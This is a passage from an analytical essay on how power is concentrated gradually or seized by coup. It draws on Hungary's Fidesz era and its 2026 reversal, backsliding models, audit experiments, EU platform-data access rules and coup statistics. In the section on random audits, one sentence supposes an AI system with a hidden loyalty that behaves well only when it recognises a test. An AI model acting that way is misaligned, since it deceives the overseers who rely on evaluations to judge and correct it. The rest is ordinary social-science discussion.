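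The new majority began by weakening the institutions that could have stopped it. In 2010 it took control of nominations to the Constitutional Court and removed most of the court's power to review budget and tax laws. In 2011 it passed a new constitution with only its own votes and enlarged the court from 11 to 15 judges. A lower retirement age forced out more than 200 ordinary judges. András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, lost his post early after criticising the judicial reforms. According to Scheppele, cited by Varol, the government also appointed loyalists to institutions including the public prosecutor's office, the audit office, the election commission and the media board. Many of these officials had terms of nine or twelve years, and changing many laws now required a two-thirds majority.

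The government also rewrote the electoral law. It cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, of which 106 went to the winners of single districts. It abolished the second round of voting, in which opposition parties could unite behind whichever of their candidates had done best in the first. It also gave the parties of district winners a bonus in the allocation of the other 93 seats. Votes for losing candidates already counted towards their party's national list. The new law added the winner's surplus votes, so a candidate who won a district by 25,000 votes to 15,000 contributed nearly 10,000 votes to their party's list.

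Money and media reinforced each other more directly. In *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (2021), the economists Adam Szeidl and Ferenc Szucs compared Hungarian media before and after changes of ownership. When an outlet passed to an owner with government connections, it received much more state advertising and reported less on government corruption. Public money thus paid for coverage that helped the government keep control of that money. In 2018, owners friendly to the government gave more than 400 outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the merger from review by the competition authority.

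| Election | Winner | Share of list votes | Seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz and ally | 52.7% | 263 of 386 | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz and ally | 44.9% | 133 of 199 | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz and ally | 49.3% | 133 of 199 | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz and ally | 54.1% | 135 of 199 | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 141 of 199 | 71% |

Hungary's 2014 election result is the best sign that the new electoral rules mattered. Fidesz's vote share fell nearly eight points from 2010, but it still won just enough seats for a two-thirds majority. However, the opposition was badly divided that year, and any system with so many single-member districts would have rewarded the largest party generously. In 2022 six opposition parties agreed on joint candidates, which should have ended the division, and Fidesz won its largest share of the vote yet. By then some of its lead was genuine support,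 though voters had formed their opinions in a media market that the government dominated.

### The election of April 2026

On 12 April 2026 Fidesz lost to Tisza, a centre-right party that had been almost unknown two years earlier. Turnout was 79 per cent, the highest since the end of communism. Fidesz fell to 39 per cent of the vote and 52 seats, and Orbán conceded the same night.

Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, was a former member of Fidesz who broke with the government in February 2024, after the president had pardoned a man convicted in a child abuse case. Most other opposition parties withdrew before the election to avoid splitting the vote, and Magyar reached voters despite a government-friendly press. His politics may also have helped. He was a conservative who shared Fidesz's opposition to the European Union's migration pact, so a disappointed Fidesz voter gave up less by switching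 to him than to the left. This fits Graham and Svolik's model, in which more voters punish undemocratic conduct when the platforms are similar. But voters were also angry about corruption and the economy, so the result doesn't prove that the model explains it.

The electoral law that Fidesz had written then helped Tisza, because it favoured whichever party came first. In 2026 Tisza won a larger share of the seats than Fidesz ever had, with a slightly smaller share of the vote than Fidesz received in 2022. Such a law entrenches a government only while it is the largest party, but loyal officials with long terms stay in office, and stay loyal to the people who appointed them, even after those people lose.

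### Losing office and removing what remains

Baka, quoted in Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar*, said the purpose of the officials Orbán left behind, such as President Tamás Sulyok, was to ensure that the old system survived a Fidesz defeat. The president's role is largely ceremonial, but he can send laws to the Constitutional Court for review. With a bare majority, Magyar could have formed a government and then faced a hostile president and court, and hundreds of provisions he could not change.

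In Poland, for example, the Law and Justice party lost its majority in 2023, but the new government was well short of the three-fifths majority it needed to override presidential vetoes. Andrzej Duda, an ally of the old government, remained president until Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported, succeeded him in 2025, so much of the planned judicial reform could not pass.

Magyar's two-thirds majority let him go much further and change the constitution. In June, parliament passed an amendment by 135 votes to 50, according to Gândul's *Parlamentul maghiar a adoptat un amendament constituțional*. It limits prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit counts time served since May 1990, which rules out Orbán, according to LB.ua's *В Угорщині планують обмежити термін повноважень премєра до восьми років* (2026). The amendment also allows the government to abolish the Sovereignty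 Protection Office, which Orbán created in 2023 and which had drawn up a list of media it considered a threat to the country.

Orbán's government had transferred nearly two dozen universities and state assets worth hundreds of billions of forints to foundations outside the state's direct control. An ordinary change of government would have left them with the foundations. The amendment also restores the state's rights as founder, so the new government can dissolve the foundations and take the assets back.

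In July parliament passed another amendment by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz absent. According to Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*, it ends Sulyok's term, restores the Constitutional Court's power over budget matters and its retirement age of 70, and reduces the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority. Lidovky.cz reports that the age limit would remove four of the court's 15 judges, including its president, Péter Polt. Magyar said beforehand that if Sulyok refused to sign, parliament would remove him and its speaker would sign instead.

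These methods are drastic, and a party trying to entrench itself could use them too. Fidesz accuses Tisza of creating an autocracy, and Human Rights Watch said the changes recalled the Fidesz era. The July amendment also bars anyone who has sat in parliament for twelve years, or won a seat at three elections, from standing again. This excludes several prominent Fidesz politicians but affects Tisza much less because it is a new party. Baka accepts that such measures have no place in a state under the rule of law, but thinks they are justified in a captured state if they lead to a new constitutional order.

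Other parts of the programme would restrain Tisza too. The eight-year limit applies to Magyar as well as to Orbán (Bayer, *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*, 2026). Tisza also plans a more proportional electoral system, which would make it harder for any single party to win the power to change the constitution (HNonline.sk, *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá*, 2026). Passing this reform would be good evidence that Tisza intends to limit its own power, because the present system gave it 71 per cent of the seats for 53 per cent of the vote.

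### How often countries recover

Hungary is one country, and the size of Tisza's victory was unusual. For a broader comparison, the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg asks thousands of experts to rate the political institutions of nearly every country. Its *Democracy Report 2025* counted 45 countries that were becoming more autocratic at the end of 2024 and 19 that were becoming more democratic. Twenty-seven of the 45 had been democracies when their decline began, and only nine of those were still democracies.

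Two studies based on V-Dem data seem to disagree about what happens after a democracy starts to decline. *How Democracies Prevail* (2021), by Boese, Edgell and colleagues, found that once a substantial decline begins, only one democracy in five avoids breaking down. *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), by Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, found that 52 per cent of all declines since 1900 led to recovery, as did 73 per cent of those in the past thirty years. In nine out of ten recoveries, democracy rose to its earlier level or higher.

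If a country stops being a democracy and becomes one again some years later, the first study counts it as a failure and the second counts it as a recovery. The second study also includes declines that began under autocracies. Together, the studies suggest that democracies seldom stop a serious decline in time but fairly often reverse it afterwards. V-Dem had stopped rating Hungary as a democracy years before Fidesz lost.

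Expert ratings may become gloomier just because backsliding gets more attention. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline. Their objection applies more to the global count than to cases such as Hungary, where the changes are written into law. But it is a reason not to read too much into small changes in a country's score.

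Recovery also seems to depend partly on luck. *Democracy in Trouble* pairs countries where democracy survived an elected leader's attack on it with similar countries where it did not. The leaders used much the same tactics in both groups, but where democracy survived, the leaders had lost their positions because of their own serious mistakes, including major policy blunders. The pardon that drove Magyar out of Fidesz was arguably a mistake of this kind.

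An election victory may also fail to transfer much power. At the end of 2015, Bermeo cited Venezuela as a hopeful case because the opposition had just won a supermajority in the legislature. But President Nicolás Maduro kept control of the courts and the army, the Supreme Court blocked the legislature's laws, and in 2017 a new assembly of his supporters took over the legislature's powers. By contrast, in Ecuador, her other example, Correa left office in 2017, and the following year voters restored presidential term limits in a referendum called by his successor, who had once been his vice-president.

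## Why gradual concentration is hard to detect

An advantage that grew over nine election cycles may take dozens to undo if opponents start late, so it matters how soon they notice it. If soldiers surround a parliament, people across the country know the same day, but they can detect a slow change only by comparing the present with an earlier time or another place and ruling out harmless causes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, argues that defenders of democracy are better prepared for obvious threats such as violent takeovers. When each step looks legal, they often disagree about whether there is a threat.

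### Two points a year

Suppose the growers start with 90 per cent of the price that buyers pay, and the clearing house keeps the rest for its costs. The five then raise the house's charges so that the growers' share falls by two percentage points a year. One careful grower decides to protest if her share falls by more than three points in a year.

| Year | Growers' share | Fall since the year before | Fall since the start |
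|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | | |
| 1 | 88% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 86% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 70% | 2 points | 20 points |

She never protests. By the tenth year she receives $2,000 less on annual sales of $10,000 than she did at the start, and her losses over the ten years total $11,000. If she had applied the same three-point limit to the total fall since the start, she would have protested in the second year, after losing $600.

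People can easily lose track of the starting figure. A grower who joins in the sixth year sees a share of 78 per cent as normal. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar problem in 1995. Each generation of researchers compared fish stocks with those at the start of their own careers, and so overlooked earlier declines.

Measuring from a fixed starting point is also difficult, because real shares move with harvests and freight costs. Suppose these chance movements are typically four points a year, and each carries over into later years. After n years the five have taken 2n points, while chance has typically moved the share by 4√n points. The deliberate fall is half the typical chance movement after one year and twice it after sixteen, by which time the five have taken 32 points. A large fall can also come from something beneficial, such as a cold store that raises everyone's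 prices. Crossing the limit is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that the five have done anything wrong.

Elected leaders also tend to proceed in small steps. The political scientist Milan Svolik listed the methods they have used to manipulate elections. Most are small changes before polling day that together make the contest unfair, and leaders resort to fraud on the day itself only when these fail. Voters may not see where an early step leads. Clayton suggests that politicians may get away with power grabs because citizens are bad at anticipating them.

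### Fear followed by relief

People may also judge a leader's actions against what they feared he would do. In *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, Grillo and Prato model a leader who first decides whether to challenge a democratic norm, and then whether to press on or partly retreat. Citizens form their expectations after the challenge. If the leader then does less than they feared, their relief improves their opinion of him.

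In the model, a citizen likes the leader's policies to a degree θ. If he pushes his challenge to a level d, where 0 means no challenge and 1 means going all the way, her satisfaction is

θ(1 + d) − d.

The first term grows because he can carry out more of his policies, and the second is her dislike of what he does to democracy. Her opinion of him is this satisfaction plus any relief, or minus any disappointment, with the relief or disappointment weighted by how much such feelings affect her. Suppose that weight is 1, her θ is 0.2, and a partial retreat means d = 0.3. After the challenge, she thinks a retreat and full escalation are equally likely.

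| What the leader does | Satisfaction | What she expected | Relief | Her opinion of him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects the norm | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Challenges it, then retreats | −0.04 | −0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Challenges it, then escalates | −0.60 | −0.32 | −0.28 | −0.88 |

A leader who challenges a norm and then retreats leaves a citizen worse off, and part of the damage remains. Yet he ends up more popular with her than if he had respected the norm, so an opinion poll would record an improvement.

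The effect depends on citizens not knowing how far the leader will go, since a retreat they expect brings them no relief. Grillo and Prato therefore think that strong parties and independent media limit the effect by making leaders more predictable. In their model, polarisation makes such challenges rarer but more severe, because the leader's actions change fewer people's minds about him.

They find the predicted pattern in several countries. In August 2019 Boris Johnson's government suspended the British Parliament for five weeks, shortly before the deadline for leaving the European Union. In polls, 46 per cent of the public opposed this and 30 per cent supported it. Johnson's net approval (the share who approve minus the share who disapprove) fell from −7 in late July to −18 in mid-September. The Supreme Court then ruled the suspension unlawful, Johnson accepted the ruling, and his net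 approval rose to +2 by the end of October. But he had also reached a new agreement with the European Union that month, which could explain the recovery by itself. In Turkey, President Erdoğan's approval fell and recovered around the time the electoral council annulled the result of the 2019 Istanbul election, but most of the fall came before the annulment.

Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, tested whether the order of a leader's steps affects how soon voters react. In January 2024, 4,234 American adults read about an imaginary governor who shared their policy views and, unless they were independents, their party. Three groups read about the same six undemocratic actions in different orders and said after each one whether they would vote to remove the governor. The mildest action was barring election officials from accepting money from non-partisan charities, and the most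 severe was proposing to abolish the bipartisan election commission.

When the governor began with the mildest action, 30 per cent of respondents voted to remove him straight away, compared with 52 per cent when he began with the most severe. Starting severely and then easing off therefore did not help him. The idea of fear and relief might suggest that it would, though Yeung did not set out to test that model. Mixing mild and severe actions delayed removal about as well as building up gradually.

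By the sixth action, 81 or 82 per cent of respondents in each of the three groups had voted at least once to remove him, so small steps delayed the reaction but did not prevent it. The delay could still be decisive, because a real governor might use it to change the rules for removing him, which the experiment kept fixed. Respondents also received a neutral description of every action instead of having to find out about it themselves. They may also have been unusually willing to remove governors. In a comparison group, 60 per cent voted at some point to remove a governor whose actions were controversial, such as vetoing a bill, but not undemocratic.

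### An innocent explanation for each step

Voters may know exactly what a leader has done but not why. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025) model a government whose reform could later help it evade the rule of law. The leader may be an ideologue, who wants the reform for its own sake, or a closet autocrat, who wants the power it brings.

Grillo et al., in their review *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, set out a simple version of the model. A reform has a size r between 0 and 1. The voter wants some reform, of size b, and loses (r − b)² if the result differs from that. If the leader is an autocrat, which has probability p, she loses a further r². His opponent would carry out no reform at all, which would cost her b². She therefore keeps the leader if

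(r − b)² + p × r² ≤ b², or r ≤ 2b / (1 + p).

If a voter wants a reform of 0.4 and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the leader is an autocrat, she will accept anything up to 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. An ideologue and an autocrat both want as much as they can get, so both propose 0.67. She can't tell from the proposal which of them she is facing, so after re-electing the leader she still puts the chance that he is an autocrat at 20 per cent, and she may end up with autocracy even if she dislikes it intensely.

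*Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding* (Nalepa, 2020) argues that Poland's judicial reforms fit this model. In the 1990s and 2000s, Poland's constitutional court struck down laws that would have exposed judges who had collaborated with the communist secret police. When the Law and Justice party came to power in 2015 and began to replace senior judges with its own sympathisers, it said it was finishing the break with communism. A government that sincerely wanted that break might have done the same as one that wanted obedient courts. Nalepa reports survey evidence that many Poles who valued the rule of law supported the party because they believed its explanation.

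Experiments in Poland partly support the model. Chiopris and Nalepa ran one around the 2019 elections and report in *Democratic Backsliding in Poland in Light of Rule of Law Accountability* (2024) that uncertainty about a leader's intentions made people with less experience of democracy more likely to re-elect him after sweeping changes. But party loyalty also affects what people believe about intentions. In the experiment described in *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power*, supporters of the party that proposed a reform to checks and balances thought its intentions were benign, while its opponents thought they were malicious. Some Law and Justice voters may therefore have believed the party's explanation because they already supported the party. A crisis can also provide an innocent explanation. *Democratic backsliding in times of crisis*, by Jelnov and Senkov, shows this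 with a model in which emergency restrictions may be either necessary or the start of authoritarian rule.

Considering the steps together can make gradual concentration easier to detect. Suppose a grower thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the five are enriching themselves on purpose, and each change they make is 1.5 times as likely if they are. One change raises her estimate to only 14 per cent, and if she forgets it before the next, she will always find the innocent explanation more convincing. If she remembers ten changes, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 ten times, or by about 58 in total, and her estimate rises to 86 per cent. This holds only if each change is separate evidence, so ten changes that all followed from one rise in freight costs should count once. If the five do exactly what honest managers would do, as the closet autocrat does in the model, the factor is 1 and no number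 of changes will expose them.

### Depending on other people's warnings

Most people have to rely on journalists, judges and auditors to notice such changes, and cannot easily check what they report. In a model by Li, Raiha and Shotts (2022), voters ignore a news source that they expect to raise false alarms, and autocratic leaders win re-election. Honest critics may respond by speaking up only when they are sure. *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* (Steimer, 2026) describes a model by the political scientists Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo in which this caution backfires.

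For example, suppose that 80 of 100 critics are honest and 20 attack the government whatever it does. If the honest critics speak up in half of all doubtful cases, they make 40 accusations for every 20 from the others. If they become cautious and speak up in only a tenth of those cases, they make eight for every 20, so 20 of every 28 accusations come from critics who would have attacked anyway. The honest accusations are now better founded, but people have more reason to dismiss any accusation as a witch-hunt.

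Observers may also depend on the people they observe. If the five choose and pay the accountant who checks the house's books, he has a reason to overlook problems. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories began to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from ending the factories' control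 over payment.

### How many people it takes to see half a point

Even an independent observer cannot see what would have happened without the coalition's influence. Researchers try to estimate this by comparing people or places exposed to the influence with similar ones that were not, as Crenson did with Gary and East Chicago. If the effect is small, they need a very large sample to detect it.

Suppose a news feed raises support for a candidate from 50 to 50.5 per cent, and a researcher compares people who use the feed with people who don't. She wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. These two requirements correspond to the figures 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of people she needs in each group,

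n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / d² ≈ 3.92 / d²,

where d is the difference in support. For a shift of half a point, d is 0.005 and she needs about 157,000 people in each group. For a shift of five points, she needs about 1,570. Reducing the shift to a tenth of its size makes the study a hundred times as large. Asking people about their views beforehand can reduce these numbers, but seldom by enough to make the larger study affordable.

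A researcher who looks for a half-point shift with only 1,570 people in each group will miss it about 94 per cent of the time. She would also find nothing 95 per cent of the time if there were no shift, so a null result gives her almost no evidence either way. A half-point shift can still matter a great deal, since it moves 50,000 votes in an electorate of ten million. Ten such shifts in succession add up to five points, which she could have detected easily if they had come all at once.

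### The case against hidden power

Because real influence can leave so little evidence, people may believe in it without any. Robert Dahl criticized this in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958). If a city's visible leaders turn out not to control it, someone who believes in a ruling elite can say that hidden leaders do. If those leaders don't control it either, they can say the same of others behind them, indefinitely. Dahl proposed a strict test, which requires that the supposed elite be a definite group, that there be a fair sample of important decisions on which its wishes conflict with other people's, and that it regularly get its way on them.

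Nelson Polsby objected that countless things fail to happen in any city, so a researcher who decides which of them the elite prevented may be assuming what she set out to prove. On this view, when ninety-five growers sign a form every year without complaint, the sensible conclusion is that they don't mind it. If both complaints and silence counted as evidence of domination, honest managers could never show that they weren't dominating anyone.

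Such claims can also help people concentrate power. Law and Justice justified its changes to the courts partly by arguing that an old bargain between liberals and communists had protected guilty people. A party that convinces voters that hidden enemies control every independent institution has an excuse to take over those institutions. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, agrees with Little and Meng that recent alarm about democracy goes beyond the objective evidence.

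Probability theory supports part of the objection. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the five are manipulating the accounts, and her search would find proof 60 per cent of the time if they were. If she finds nothing, she should lower her estimate to about 15 per cent. Finding nothing could raise it only if honest managers were more likely than dishonest ones to leave incriminating traces. A weaker search should lower it less. The study with 1,570 people in each group would almost always miss a half-point shift, so finding nothing there should hardly change an estimate of 30 per cent.

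### Gaventa's valley

The best-known attempt to answer the objection is John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), a study of a coal-mining valley on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. A British-owned company had held most of the land there since the late nineteenth century. The residents were poor and had obvious reasons to complain, but in most years few of them did.

Gaventa examined how their silence had come about rather than treating it as proof of anything. Miners had organised and gone on strike, most bitterly in the early 1930s, and employers and local officials had defeated them with evictions, dismissals and violence. He also compared them with miners elsewhere. When reformers challenged Tony Boyle, the corrupt president of the miners' union, in 1969 and 1972, Boyle kept strong support in the valley's district, even in 1972, when he lost the union-wide election. Finally,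 Gaventa found that after residents gained outside help and new organisations in the 1970s, some challenged the company over its low taxes and the damage from strip mining.

Gaventa's explanation would have been much weaker if the valley had no history of defeated protest, or if residents had shown no interest in challenging the company once they had help. The study gives good grounds for doubting that their silence meant consent, but weaker grounds for thinking that power had changed what they wanted, because someone who may lose her house for complaining has an obvious reason to keep quiet. Support for Boyle also has other possible explanations, including a rise in miners' pensions shortly before the 1969 vote.

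### What would count against the claim

Anyone who claims that the five exercise structural control should say in advance which findings would change their mind. If the growers received a clear account of the quality fund and a form with no preset clause, and most still chose to pay, the claim that the clause survives through inattention would be wrong. If similar clearing houses whose members wrote their own forms charged the same levy, the five's control of the form would probably explain little. The claim of structural control would also be much weaker if the five often failed to get their way when other growers disagreed, or if other growers gained as much from the fund as the five did.

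If the five lost control of the form for a season and nothing changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because their past market reports might still be influencing the growers. Letting the growers try a season without the fund before they choose would help to test this. Similarly, paying people to use Bing revealed more about Google's default than asking them to choose a search engine.

### Random audits and whistleblowers

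Random selection prevents the people under investigation from preparing the cases that an auditor will see. Suppose the five have overcharged 19 of the other 95 growers. An accountant who picks ten of the 95 accounts at random has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the 19. If the five choose the ten accounts, he may well see none of the 19.

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken tested how audits affected corruption in road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Projects normally had about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit, but randomly chosen villages were told that an audit was certain. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate their true cost. Guaranteed audits reduced the share of spending that was missing by eight percentage points. However, project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, which the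 audits were less likely to catch. People can respond to an audit by switching to a method it does not measure. An AI system with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its users, might similarly behave well only when it recognises a test.

Whistleblowers can reveal methods that an auditor would not think to look for. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where they can collect a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14 per cent in industries without such rewards. The rewards may not explain the whole gap, because health care differs from other industries in other ways. Whistleblowers are probably less useful against gradual change, because each employee may see only one lawful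 step and have no offence to report.

### Access to platform data in 2026

Outsiders who study a social media platform usually depend on the company for data. The European Union's Digital Services Act is meant to change this for very large platforms and search engines, defined as those that at least 10 per cent of the EU's population use every month. In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to this group (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It classed ChatGPT as a search engine. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, attributes this partly to the law's lack of a category for AI services.

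Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to obtain data for studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts, and has applied since 2023. Article 40(4) covers data that only the company can see. It came fully into effect in October 2025, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026).

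Platforms decide which researchers qualify for access to public data. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that X accepted only 4.7 per cent of the requests it received. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a research group, access to public data until the end of June so that it could study risks around the Hungarian election. The group had lost an earlier case about a German election because the court thought it had waited too long to sue.

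In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's promises to provide free access, process applications faster and stop forbidding eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, points out that outsiders can check these promises only by applying and comparing the results. Until then, a public tracker of applications had not recorded X giving any researcher direct access. The tracker covers only researchers who chose to share their correspondence, so X may have accepted a few others.

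For non-public data, a national regulator decides whether the researcher qualifies and, if so, orders the company to provide the data. The company can ask for changes, and the two sides may go to mediation. This removes the company's control over who may study it, but much depends on Ireland's regulator, because most of the largest platforms have their European base there. According to *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, an account by the law firm Matheson from the first half of 2026, the Irish regulator had not yet ordered any company to provide data and had reportedly rejected one application.

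The Act also requires the companies to assess their own risks every year and to have outside auditors examine their safeguards. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the resulting reports as long, legalistic and often hard to understand. They have built a public library that lets people search the reports with an AI assistant and compare companies from year to year. The library makes it easier to measure change against a fixed baseline, but it covers only what the companies and their auditors chose to report.

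Researchers who obtain data may still get an incomplete picture. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) cites studies in which the official research tools left out about half of what Instagram showed users on its Explore page and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed. Around a fifth of posts became unavailable within weeks. Platforms also keep changing their algorithms, and TikTok's auditors could not verify whether it had made changes during the period they examined.

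Even complete records of what a feed displayed would not show how it affected people's opinions. Measuring that takes surveys or experiments, and outside researchers can rarely recruit 157,000 people for each group. A platform with tens of millions of users can do so easily, and may already have run such tests for its own purposes. Regulators could in principle use Article 40(4) to order the platform to give researchers access to the results, if they are willing to do so.

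## Gradual concentration compared with coercive takeover

A coup can be detected without an audit, because people across the capital know about it within hours. Even so, about half of all coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded. Other soldiers are best placed to stop a coup, but many of them spend those hours trying to work out which side will win.

### Officers who want to be on the winning side

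The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed participants for about 300 hours. In *Seizing Power* (2014), he argues that a coup is a coordination problem among officers, much like the growers' problem over the clause. Officers can't easily tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains.

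Suppose an officer would lose his post if he stayed loyal to a government that fell, and would face prison or execution if he joined a coup that failed. He rates the first loss at 2 and the second at 10. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, his expected loss is 2p if he stays loyal and 10(1 − p) if he joins. He does better to join only if p is above 10/12, or about 83 per cent. If all the officers think the coup will probably fail, they stay loyal and it fails. If they all think it is nearly certain to succeed, they join and it succeeds, even though their opinion of the government may be the same in both cases.

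Plotters therefore try to make their victory look inevitable. Singh calls this "making a fact", and a review in Australian Outlook describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. A radio or television broadcast is ideal for this because it creates common knowledge among the officers.

Governments can use broadcasts in the same way. On 23 February 1981, Spanish civil guards took the members of parliament hostage and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia, while several other commanders waited to see what would happen. Shortly after one in the morning, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and said he had ordered the armed forces to uphold the constitution. The coup was over by the next day. The king had also telephoned commanders individually, so the broadcast alone does not explain the coup's failure.

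Singh's evidence on rank supports his theory. Generals succeeded more often than colonels, and more than twice as often as the lowest ranks. If firepower decided coups, colonels should have done best, because they command fighting units directly. Generals can call meetings and send orders through official channels, which helps them influence what other officers expect. They may also be better at judging when a coup would work, and so attempt fewer hopeless ones. Singh's main example is Ghana, as Anderson (2016) notes, so much of the detailed evidence about how officers reasoned comes from one country.

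Few people are in a position to try a coup. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) finds that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020, with high-ranking officers the largest group, and that civilians led few.

### How often coups succeed

The most widely used figures on coups come from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), which defines a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the executive. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days, and they still update their data. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* reports 491 attempts in the updated data, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports 245 successes between 1950 and 2024, almost exactly half. The success rate varies widely between countries. Eight of 12 attempts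 succeeded in Syria, but none of 13 did in Venezuela.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, uses a wider definition and covers 1945 to early 2026. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed coups and 281 conspiracies that never became an attempt. By this count, 54 per cent of attempted coups succeeded, but only 41 per cent of all recorded plots did. Neither figure includes undiscovered plots.

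*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out that plotters who fail risk prison, exile or death, and sometimes their families suffer too, so they tend to act only when their prospects look good. These rates therefore do not mean that an average group of discontented officers would have an even chance. The plotters' caution also helps explain why coup attempts are rare but often succeed. The 491 attempts are spread over more than 12,000 country-years, or about one per country every 25 years.

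### The two routes side by side

The table compares a typical military coup with a typical gradual effort by an elected leader, a company or a group such as the growers' five.

| | Coercive takeover | Gradual concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | Enough armed people to deter the rest, and later the officials who run the state | Officials, suppliers, voters or users, many of whom don't know what they are contributing to |
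| What is visible | The seizure itself, usually within hours | Separate steps, many of them lawful, whose total effect shows only against an earlier baseline |
| When resistance can form | Before the attempt if the plot leaks, otherwise mostly in the first hours and days | At any time over many years, but seldom at a moment when everyone objects at once |
| What failure costs | Prison, exile or death | Often a lost vote, a fine or dismissal, after which the group may try again |
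| How fast it works | Days | Years or decades |
| How reversible it is | A coup can collapse at once, but removing an established junta may take a revolt, another coup or a negotiated election | Opponents can undo single steps, but each step may make the next correction harder |

Both gradual concentration and coercive takeover have often been reversed. Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found in *Coups and Democracy* (2014) that most successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, while most of those after 1991 led to competitive elections within five years. They attribute much of the change to Western governments, which made aid depend on elections more often after the Cold War. Democracies have also often recovered after declining, as in Hungary.

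Gradual concentration and coercive takeover require cooperation from different people, which affects who can attempt each. The head of a water company or a search engine commands no troops and could not stage a coup, but may be able to change a standard contract or the order of search results.

### Twenty years without exposure

A rough calculation can compare the risks. Suppose a group is gaining power by degrees and each year there is a 3 per cent chance that someone exposes it, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance that it remains unexposed for twenty years is

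0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54.

This is close to the historical success rate of coups. But the 3 per cent is invented, and small changes in it add up over two decades.

| Chance of exposure each year | Unexposed after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 3% | 74% | 54% | 40% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 21% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 4% |

The yearly risk of exposure is also unlikely to stay constant. If it starts at 3 per cent and rises by one percentage point a year, perhaps because more people have to know, only 7 per cent of such efforts remain secret for twenty years. If the group gradually gains control of the auditors and the press, so that the risk falls by a tenth of its value each year, 77 per cent remain secret for that long.

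Exposure usually harms the group less than a failed coup would. Suppose the group values success at 100, a failed coup at −100 and exposure at −20. A coup with an even chance of success then has an expected value of zero. If twenty years without exposure counted as success, the gradual effort would have an expected value of 0.54 × 100 − 0.46 × 20, or about 45.

But a group can go unexposed for twenty years because it has achieved very little. If only one in six unexposed groups succeeds, the average gain falls to about 9, which the expected loss from exposure cancels out. A general of 60 may then prefer the coup, since the gradual route is worth no more and its outcome isn't known for twenty years.

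Gradual concentration can succeed even if it is exposed. Viktor Orbán kept winning elections for more than a decade while his critics described what he was doing. If the other growers discover the quality fund after ten seasons, the five will already have collected $95,000, as much as they would have gained by locking the warehouse, and they may not have to pay it back.

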